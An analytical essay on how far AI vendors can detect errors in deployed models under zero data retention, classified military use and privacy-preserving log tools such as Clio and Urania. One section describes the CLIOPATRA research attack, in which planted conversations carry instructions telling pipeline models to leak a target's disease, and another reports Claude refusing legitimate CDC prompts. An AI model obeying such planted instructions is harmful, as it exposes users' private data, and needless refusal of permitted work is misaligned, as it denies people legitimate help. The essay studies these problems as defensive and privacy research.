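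Whether Anthropic can see traffic to its strongest models now depends partly on whether the user is an individual or an institution. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible organisations temporary ZDR on Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their own internal applications. The June retention rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. If the patient asks Fable 5.1 about ibuprofen on a personal plan, Anthropic keeps the text for at least 30 days, but it may keep nothing when her bank uses the same model to decide whether to freeze her account.

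### Claude on classified networks

Military use fits the premise better than banking does. Anthropic has said that American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a set of versions that Anthropic built for national-security customers.

How much of this Anthropic could see became a legal question in 2026. After the company refused to drop its contractual restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. The department argued, among other things, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

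Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, states that once the department deploys Claude in a classified environment, the company cannot access the model, see how anyone uses it, or operate or read any monitoring system there. In practice, Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment.

In the other case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this account as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic can't view the department's prompts, and it can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. Its usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" that it has no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores. With an ordinary ZDR customer, the vendor can see more, because it normally still receives the classifier's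 label.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress how little it could see, since the government's case had rested on the opposite. But the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still ruled for the government in September 2026, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority relied on a broader statute and held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access afterwards. Anthropic has challenged that ruling. The two courts disagree about whether Anthropic is a risk, but neither decision depends on Anthropic being able to read what soldiers type.

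Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because of the risk of errors. It told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake might do. It also thought a surveillance system built on Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic could forbid both uses in a contract, but it couldn't check whether they were happening or how often Claude got something wrong.

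The same is true of uses that Anthropic allows, such as analysing foreign intelligence. Anthropic told the California court that, outside the negotiations over restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. Claude may have worked well, but a vendor would receive the same feedback if analysts were not noticing silent errors.

Before each new Claude model goes into operation, the department and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and learns from them only what the department chooses to share.

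The Department of Defense was due to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. How much the replacement vendors can see of their systems' errors depends on their own agreements with the department.

### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI reached an agreement on classified use at the end of February 2026, just as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says OpenAI will supply its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safety software itself and can update the classifiers. The company says this will let it verify independently that the department is not using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI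 engineers with security clearances will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

OpenAI does not say whether these employees may read prompts and outputs, or how much of what the classifiers find can leave the classified network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the reported safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the press obtained. He was criticising a rival that had just won the work his company was losing, but OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to say he was wrong.

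OpenAI designed these arrangements to catch misuse, so its classifiers probably wouldn't flag an intelligence summary that confuses two men with the same name. The engineers may be more useful for finding such mistakes, because an analyst who notices one can show it to someone who has clearance and understands the model. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, draws on contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain and describes the relationship between the military and four AI companies as intimate. People who work that closely together presumably talk about what goes wrong, even where the vendor has no logs.

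So a vendor may still learn about errors on a classified network, depending largely on who runs the software and whether any of the vendor's staff have clearance. By May 2026 the department had agreements with seven companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). The seven include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI asked the department to offer its terms to every AI company, but some of the seven may not have them.

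### A million people a week

Some of the most dangerous conversations take place in ordinary consumer chats, which vendors can usually store and examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The table's last column applies those percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

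| What the conversation shows | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Even so, news outlets such as Dataconomy (2025) fairly reported that more than a million people a week were having conversations that suggested suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's economists counted about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025. If 0.05% of those showed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT was answering roughly 1.3 million such messages a day.

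Fewer people check these answers before they might cause harm. A doctor reads the hospital's summary before acting on it, and a lawyer normally reads a contract before a client signs, but someone who asks a chatbot about suicide may be the only person who sees the reply.

Because OpenAI could examine this traffic, it could study the answers as well as the topics. It estimated that, compared with the 15 August version, an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. OpenAI published the reductions but not the rates, so readers can't tell how many people received a bad reply before or after the update.

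Having the text did not guarantee that OpenAI would recognise the danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. Some risks also emerge only gradually, and OpenAI describes the signals as subtle and sometimes "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". Suicidal messages are also rare, which makes them harder to pick out. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of suicidal messages and 99% of all others. In a million messages, about 500 would be suicidal. The classifier would catch 495 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 20 harmless messages for every suicidal one.

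Clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is either. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated more than 1,800 of the models' responses for OpenAI agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time.

OpenAI therefore also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations before release. On one set of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. A vendor can run such a test without reading users' chats, but it can't use the result to estimate how often the model fails real users, because it chose the conversations for their difficulty.

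### Shares that vendors don't publish

The premise that the most consequential uses are hidden holds reasonably well for institutions, particularly armies and regulated businesses, but badly for individuals. To find out which group has more of the dangerous errors, we would need to know how much traffic each produces under each set of privacy terms. Vendors rarely publish this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave the share of its traffic under zero data retention when announcing new safeguards for customers on those terms.

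The available substitutes, revenue and customer counts, don't help much. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. But many businesses accept the default terms, and one long programming session can cost more than a thousand questions about medicines. A customer count would give a bank with 200,000 staff the same weight as a clinic with six. Vendors could calculate the share from metadata, though they may not want competitors to know it.

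The share of traffic a vendor can see also changes when its privacy terms change. Suppose a vendor offers zero data retention (ZDR) on its best model, and a third of its business traffic moves to ZDR within a month. Its engineers would then see fewer errors, even if the model had not improved.

### The chance of seeing one error

Suppose a model makes the mistake about the blood thinner *m* times in a month. Call the visible share of traffic *v*, and the fraction of visible traffic that somebody reviews *r*. Any one mistake then has a chance of *vr* of reaching a reviewer and a chance of 1 − *vr* of escaping. All of them escape with probability (1 − *vr*)^*m*, so the chance that the vendor sees at least one is:

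1 − (1 − *vr*)^*m*

The table shows the result when reviewers read 1% of what is visible.

| Visible share of traffic | Chance of seeing at least one of 100 mistakes | Mistakes needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | About 300 |
| 40% | 33% | About 750 |
| 5% | 5% | About 6,000 |

The last column matters most to patients. If one mistake in 50 injures someone, a vendor that sees all of its traffic has a 95% chance of seeing an example by the time about six people have been hurt. A vendor that sees 5% of its traffic reaches the same chance after about 120 injuries.

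Only the product of *v* and *r* enters the formula, so a vendor can make up for poor visibility by reviewing more. If it can see 5% of its traffic and reviews a fifth of that, its chance returns to 63%. People could hardly read so much, but software might. (Some analysis software shows staff only patterns that involve enough users, and then one example is not enough.)

The formula is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that each mistake falls into visible or hidden traffic independently of the others, but real faults cluster. If all 100 mistakes come from one hospital whose software mangles medication lists, either all of them are visible or none are. With a 40% chance that the hospital's terms let the vendor see its traffic, the vendor's chance of seeing a mistake falls from 33% to 25%.

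Second, it assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they read. They will almost certainly recognise Thai characters in an English letter as a mistake, but they are much less likely to recognise a wrong drug. If reviewers recognise only half of the mistakes they read, the 33% becomes 18%.

A larger problem is that the formula works only if the vendor can see the same share of the mistakes as of the traffic. A vendor might be able to see 60% of all requests but only 5% of those from hospitals. If the mistake occurs only in hospitals, the correct value of *v* is 5%. If it occurs only on a classified network where the vendor can see nothing, *v* is zero, and reviewing more of the visible traffic can't reveal the mistake.

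### Missing at random, and not at random

Statisticians face the same difficulty when people skip survey questions. What they can conclude from the answers they have depends on why the rest are missing.

Data are missing at random if, once the analyst takes account of everything already known about a case, the chance that it is missing does not depend on the unseen value. In symbols, let *X* be what the vendor knows about a request, such as the customer's industry and the length of the prompt. The condition is then:

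P(hidden | wrong answer, *X*) = P(hidden | *X*)

The name is misleading. The condition requires only that, among requests that look the same to the vendor, the hidden ones go wrong as often as the visible ones. It can therefore hold even if hospitals hide far more of their traffic than shops do.

A hypothetical vendor handles a million requests, 200,000 from hospitals and 800,000 from everyone else. It can see 5% of the hospital requests and 60% of the others. The model gets 20 in 10,000 hospital requests wrong and 2 in 10,000 of the others.

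| | Requests | Visible requests | Mistakes | Visible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 200,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 800,000 | 480,000 | 160 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 490,000 | 560 | 116 |

A vendor that reviewed all 490,000 visible requests, nearly half of its traffic, would find 116 mistakes, about a fifth of the total. If it ignored where the requests came from, it would estimate an error rate of about 2.4 in 10,000, when the true rate is 5.6.

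If the data are missing at random, the vendor can correct this by measuring the error rate in each group separately and weighting each rate by the group's real size, which gives 5.6 again. To do so, it needs metadata, which it normally still has under ZDR, and at least some visible requests in every group. If every children's hospital used ZDR, the vendor could not use weighting to find the error rate for children's hospitals.

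Data are missing not at random when hiding is still correlated with errors after the vendor adjusts for everything it knows. An error that nobody has noticed can't cause a customer to choose ZDR, so the correlation usually has another source. For example, the hospitals that insist on ZDR might treat the most complicated patients, whose records more often contain two conflicting medication lists. The vendor can measure the length of those records but can't see the conflict, so a correction based on length alone would underestimate how often the hidden summaries are wrong.

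The vendor can't tell from the data it can see which of these situations it is in, because the evidence that would distinguish them is in the text it doesn't have.

### Three thousand clean summaries

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen summaries from visible traffic against the patients' records and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance is just under 5%. The vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate in visible traffic is below about 0.1%. (A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean cases.)

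The result depends on the reviewers too. If they would have caught only half of the mistakes, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.

The 3,000 summaries by themselves are not evidence about the hidden traffic. If 40% of summaries are visible, the overall error rate is 40% of the visible rate plus 60% of the hidden rate. The first part is at most about 0.04%. The second could in principle be anything from zero, if every hidden summary is right, to 60%, if every one is wrong. We can reject the 60% figure because doctors would have noticed so many errors, but not on the basis of the 3,000 summaries. Checking 30,000 summaries and finding no errors would lower the limit on the visible rate tenfold but barely change the range for the total.

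To narrow the range, the vendor has to assume how the error rates of hidden and visible summaries compare. If hidden summaries go wrong no more often than visible ones, the limit for all traffic is 0.1%. If they go wrong up to twice as often, the limit is 0.16%, and if up to ten times as often, it is 0.64%. A vendor that quotes an error rate for its model could publish a few such figures and let a hospital decide which assumption fits its own patients.

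### Whether the two kinds of traffic are alike

The assumption is easier to accept when the same version of a model, on the same servers, does the same kind of work in both places. Those conditions can fail without customers knowing. The August 2025 routing bug affected requests on Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic can't read the traffic, much less than requests sent directly to Anthropic. Hidden errors are therefore not necessarily more frequent than visible ones.

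Metadata can provide some evidence about hidden requests. If they resemble visible requests in length, language and features, the two are more likely to involve similar tasks. Satisfaction ratings from Claude Code users under ZDR could show whether those users are unusually unhappy, but would reveal little about errors they don't notice.

A customer that changes its terms offers a better comparison. If a hospital generated summaries under default logging in May and switched to ZDR in June, the vendor could check the May summaries, with the hospital's agreement, before the log expired. The June summaries are probably similar, unless the hospital used the new terms to extend the system to its psychiatric ward. Customers who adopt ZDR so that they can use AI for their most sensitive work, as Anthropic's customer hoped to do with its new safeguards, have no earlier period of that work to compare.

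Almost none of the conditions hold on classified networks. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that its ordinary models may refuse to work with, so the public uses a different model. The tasks also differ, and Anthropic doesn't even have the risk scores.

Whether an answer is right can also depend on who is asking. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem once it became aware of it. Reading a million consumer chats might not have revealed the problem, because Anthropic may want Claude to refuse a stranger's detailed question about a dangerous pathogen, and the refusal is an error only when the person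 asking is a government epidemiologist.

A sample of the hidden traffic would remove much of the guesswork. The hospital's pharmacists could draw 300 summaries at random, compare them with the records and send the vendor only the number of mistakes. If they found none, the error rate at that hospital would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That limit is ten times higher than the one from 3,000 visible summaries, but it applies to the patients the vendor can't see.

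## Tools that analyse logs without showing them to staff

A vendor that stores millions of conversations can have software analyse them and show its staff only the patterns. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, which the company built to learn what people use Claude for without having reviewers read their chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic also uses it to look for misuse. Finding wrong answers is harder than either of these tasks, and Clio's design adds to the difficulty.

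### From a chat to a cluster

If the patient's question about ibuprofen were in Clio's sample, Clio would first extract attributes of the conversation, called "facets". Ordinary code can compute some of these, such as the number of turns. For others, such as what the user wanted, a small Claude model reads the conversation and answers a question about it. Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid all proper nouns, including the names of people and places. The result might be "The user asked whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner."

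Another model converts this sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups similar embeddings into a set number of clusters. The patient's question would probably join others about combining medicines. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because people running coordinated abuse could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice.

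Clio applies a reporting threshold, discarding any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger Claude model writes a title and a two-sentence description. It works from 50 random summaries inside the cluster and 50 similar ones just outside it, so that the description captures what sets the cluster apart. Its instructions forbid including private information. A model then rates each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score too low. Analysts browse the rest as a map or a tree of topics.

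The whole process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute some of the difference to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests.

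None of these tests measured whether Claude had answered correctly. If Clio filed a chat about ibuprofen under health, that would count as a success whether Claude had wrongly approved the drug or warned against it.

Clio's privacy audit used a model to check for private information at each stage of a run on 5,000 real conversations. The model found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. It had scored 98% on a separate test of 1,237 examples, so its results deserve some weight. But the audit measured accidental leaks and did not test deliberate attempts to make Clio reveal private information.

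### Looking for misuse without a threshold

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the reporting threshold and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a suspicious cluster back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems before the 2024 American elections and after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

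Clio has also helped to find errors in Anthropic's classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison worked because the researchers had a second assessment of every conversation, and because a reader can usually tell from the text alone that a conversation about a game monster is harmless.

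Unnecessary refusals are another error that a reader can often spot from the text. Willison quotes an Anthropic speaker who said the company looks at the topics involved and hires people to write new examples on them, without using the conversations. Anthropic could do something similar with drug interactions, but only after learning that Claude's answers about them were wrong.

Ordinary research runs keep the threshold, so they could omit ten patients who received the same bad advice, even though a misuse run could show ten accounts producing spam. Nothing technical prevents Anthropic from letting a few authorised pharmacists work without a threshold, as its safety staff do. Users might object to this more than to spam checks, because the pharmacists would be reading about their illnesses.

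The paper's results cover only personal accounts on the Free and Pro plans. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations. It excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) from both analyses.

### Outside researchers and their questions

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

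The 2024 paper mostly sorted chats by the task the user wanted done. In the pilot, researchers wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. These questions can be about Claude's behaviour, such as how many times it corrected itself, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The tool tallies answers that are numbers or multiple choice. A researcher could in principle ask whether Claude's advice contradicted something the user had said earlier, which comes much closer to measuring errors than a list of topics does.

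The pilot still left out business and API customers. The Claude Code conversations that METR studied came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic's staff also read every cluster description before sharing it, a step the 2024 paper did not include. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

Under Anthropic's terms for research interviews completed after 23 March 2026, participants agree that the company may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their own Claude usage. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, which rules out analysing any specific individual's behaviour, though the company may use a tool other than Clio for the interviews.

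The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Like OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide, this suggests that vendors can find plenty of high-stakes use in consumer chats. The group also found that friction between people and Claude was common, and often useful because it made people clarify what they wanted. However, looking for friction, like relying on feedback buttons, doesn't reveal silent errors.

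These figures depend on Claude's judgement of each conversation, and Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can lead to misleading categories. It says that "because no one can read the underlying conversations, these errors are hard to catch". The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But people in WildChat use chatbots more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there failed on the Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

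The tool can also exaggerate harm. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault every time, however small, and the clusters will make it look as if nearly everything went wrong. The standard instructions for naming clusters make this worse by telling the model to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to run a separate classifier first and study only the conversations it flags. Anyone using such a tool to estimate how often Claude gives bad medical advice would need to do the same, and also check some of the answers against real cases.

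METR could make such a check because it had completion times from an earlier study of developers. It asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, and the estimates correlated with those times. For medication errors, the equivalent would be a set of summaries that pharmacists had already marked.

### Planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could make a tool like Clio reveal what one person had told a chatbot. They attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. The attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker plants conversations similar to the target's, so that they all fall into the same cluster and the cluster passes the reporting threshold. The planted text also includes instructions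 for the models in the pipeline to repeat the private detail in the cluster's description.

The researchers hid 100 invented medical chats, one at a time, among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attack found the right disease for up to 39 of the 100 targets. A model guessing from the known facts alone got 22 right. A more cautious attacker, which guessed only when the description clearly matched the target, answered in 17 cases and was right every time. Models from other companies leaked more, and one did so in up to 65% of cases with nearly perfect precision. The main experiments left out Clio's final privacy check, but the researchers tested such checks separately and found them unreliable.

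Larger samples offered more protection. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack on Claude models worked for only 2% of targets, though every answer it produced was still correct.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was looking at better filtering and tighter access. For the pilot, it had hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged them impractical, because it publishes a sample's dates only afterwards and the planted text would have to be randomly selected. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance, and that people already run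 large numbers of automated accounts.

Anthropic seems to have the better argument on practicality for now. If a study sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attacker who needed 49 planted chats in the sample would have to create about 49,000, and the patient's own chat would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled. But this protection depends on the volume of traffic, so it would weaken if Anthropic studied a small group, such as people who ask about one rare disease. Studies of small groups are also the most likely to reveal a specialised error.

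### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards depend on models following their instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on what a report can reveal. Take two sets of conversations, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one of them includes the patient's chat. A method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible reports:

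Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a report that had a 1% chance of appearing without the patient's chat has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ (delta). Researchers set δ to a tiny number, such as one in a million. Someone who reads the report can't learn much about whether the patient's chat was in the data, no matter what else they know or how many conversations they have planted.

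One way to protect privacy is to add random noise to the results of an analysis. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, applies this idea to chatbot logs. Peter Kairouz, who co-wrote it, later helped write the attack on Clio.

Like Clio, Urania first turns each conversation into a short summary and then an embedding. It places the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the counts and skips clusters whose noisy count is below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the summaries and picks up to five keywords per summary from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals too, and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the cluster's description.

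Urania differs from Clio in that last step. The model that writes Clio's descriptions receives summaries of real chats, and it could repeat a private detail if it failed to follow its instructions. Urania's equivalent receives only the keywords that remain after noise is added. Its output can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because further processing of a differentially private result causes no additional privacy loss.

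The guarantee covers only what Urania publishes, and the vendor still holds every conversation. It also protects each conversation separately, so if the patient had ten chats about her blood thinner, the formula would allow ten times the ε for all ten together.

### The price of the guarantee

Anthropic had not published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version and ran both it and Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's.

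Each noisy step uses some of the privacy budget, and the values of ε add up. The totals in the table include an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and another 1 for building the keyword list.

| Researchers' label | ε for cluster centres | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
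| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting offers less protection than its name suggests. With a total ε of 5, a report can be up to 148 times as likely with the patient's chat as without it. With a total ε of 17, the factor is about 24 million. These are worst cases, and the real leak is probably much smaller. But the settings that preserved most of the topics offered almost no formal protection, while the setting with the strongest protection lost nine-tenths of them.

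Most of the loss came from the noisy clustering. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting and 300 at the strongest. Moving from "very low" to "low" privacy reduced the number of clusters by only 11% but the topic overlap by 36%, and the researchers suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation. They couldn't tell which kinds, and a vendor looking for errors would want to know whether they included unusual medical questions.

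Urania did better on other measures. A language model that compared the two sets of summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. However, when it scored each set separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference may not mean much. The researchers think people would notice the loss of detail more than the model did. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio labelled the cluster "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania labelled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Urania's keyword list may have had no word for Russian. If it also had no word for blood thinners, Urania's summaries would not mention them, however much data it analysed.

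Liu and colleagues also ran a simple leak test, using a detector to identify whether a set of 100 conversations included a particular sensitive one. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. Both methods therefore leaked little to an unsophisticated attacker, and the case for Urania depends more on how well it protects against determined attackers.

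Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Google's image model, Nano Banana, to create or edit pictures. Urania suits the study of viral trends because they involve enough people to remain detectable despite the noise. Researchers are also working on successors. *SHIP* (2026) describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio and compares it with other methods that offer strict privacy guarantees.

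### Forty accounts

A reporting threshold and poor visibility can together hide a fault that neither would hide alone. Suppose a fault affects 40 accounts in a month and the vendor can see 30% of its traffic, so about 12 of those accounts appear in the analysis. If the tool reports only patterns that involve at least 25 accounts, nobody will see the fault. If the vendor could see all of its traffic, the tool would count all 40 accounts and report the fault.

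If each of the 40 accounts independently has a 30% chance of being visible, the chance that at least 25 are visible is about 1 in 50,000.

Most analyses also use only a sample of the visible conversations. The table shows how many accounts a fault must affect for the sample to include 25 of them on average, if each account has one affected conversation.

| Visible share of traffic | Share of visible traffic sampled | Accounts the fault must affect |
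|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 25 |
| 30% | 100% | About 83 |
| 30% | 10% | About 830 |
| 5% | 10% | 5,000 |

The threshold of 25 is an illustration, since Anthropic does not publish its own. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would raise its minimums substantially in future studies, so that descriptions would be less likely to identify a particular piece of software. If a vendor raised its threshold from 25 to 100, a fault in traffic with 30% visibility would have to affect about 330 accounts instead of 83 to meet it. The higher threshold may be reasonable for a published study, but it would be a poor choice for an internal search for medication errors, where the vendor could protect patients' privacy by limiting who sees the results.

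Differential privacy has a threshold of its own, which the vendor can calculate. Liu and colleagues use a rule that counts how many people have a given label, adds noise and releases the label only if the noisy count is greater than τ (tau). If each person contributes one label:

τ = ⌈(1/ε) · ln((e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1)δ))⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the fraction is about 462,000 and its natural logarithm is about 13.04, so τ is 14. The noise makes the cut-off gradual.

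| Accounts in the analysis | Fixed minimum of 25 | Noisy rule with τ = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Hidden | 4% chance of release |
| 15 | Hidden | 73% |
| 20 | Hidden | 99.8% |
| 40 | Shown | Certain |

The formal rule is less strict here than the fixed minimum, but it probably still hides the 12 visible accounts. It becomes much stricter when each person can contribute more: if every account may supply five labels under the same overall guarantee, τ rises to 66. A fault that affects 40 accounts would then have about a 1 in 400 chance of appearing, even if the vendor could see all 40.

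### Rare errors inside common topics

A fault can meet the threshold and still not appear in any description. Clio groups conversations mainly by what people asked for, so bad answers about ibuprofen would be in the same cluster as good ones. If the cluster held 5,000 conversations and 40 contained the fault, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that the 50 summaries given to the describing model included any of the 40. Even if they did, the model would probably still omit the fault, because it is instructed to write a title that fits most of the cluster. The ban on proper nouns could also remove the brand name of a drug that all 40 patients were taking.

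A more specific question would help, such as whether the advice contradicts anything the user said about their medicines. The tool can then tally the answers without relying on a cluster's title, and even a suppressed category may be detectable by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of users in a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining user must have shown high frustration. An analyst could find a single contradiction the same way, but would learn only that it existed. The analyst would also have to suspect the fault before asking, whereas Clio's main attraction is that it can reveal problems nobody has thought of.

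Thresholds count accounts regardless of how serious an error is. A fatal dose recommended to three people will not produce an easily visible pattern, though a common word misspelled for 10,000 people will. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious, and that it can't prove that a pattern is absent. A vendor could partly compensate by using a model to rate how much harm each answer might do and sending the worst cases to a clinician. But the clinician would then be reading individual conversations, which these tools are designed to avoid.

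### When the reader makes the same mistake

Models can also misread the logs. In experiments on Clio, Annamalai and colleagues found a case in which the first summary named a different disease from the one in the chat. They were using Alibaba's model Qwen, and they suspect that Clio's prompts, which Anthropic wrote for Claude, didn't suit it. An analyst who saw only the clusters could not have noticed the error.

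A model that checks logs is less likely to catch mistakes it would also make. Suppose Claude relies on the older of two medication lists and wrongly tells a doctor that a patient has stopped taking her blood thinner. If another copy of Claude checks that summary against the same record, it may rely on the same list and report that the summary matches the record. A checker that catches 90% of errors overall might catch only 10% of this kind, so it would flag about four of 40 affected summaries. That would be too few to pass the threshold, even if the checker could see every log.

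A newer model or one from another company may do better. For example, Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug that Opus 4.6 had missed. A different model may still share some weaknesses, particularly if both models learned from similar text, so the vendor would have to test it on cases where people have already confirmed the right answer. A simple program that compares drug names in the record and the summary would avoid this problem for this one fault and cost almost nothing to run.

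### Text that nobody stored

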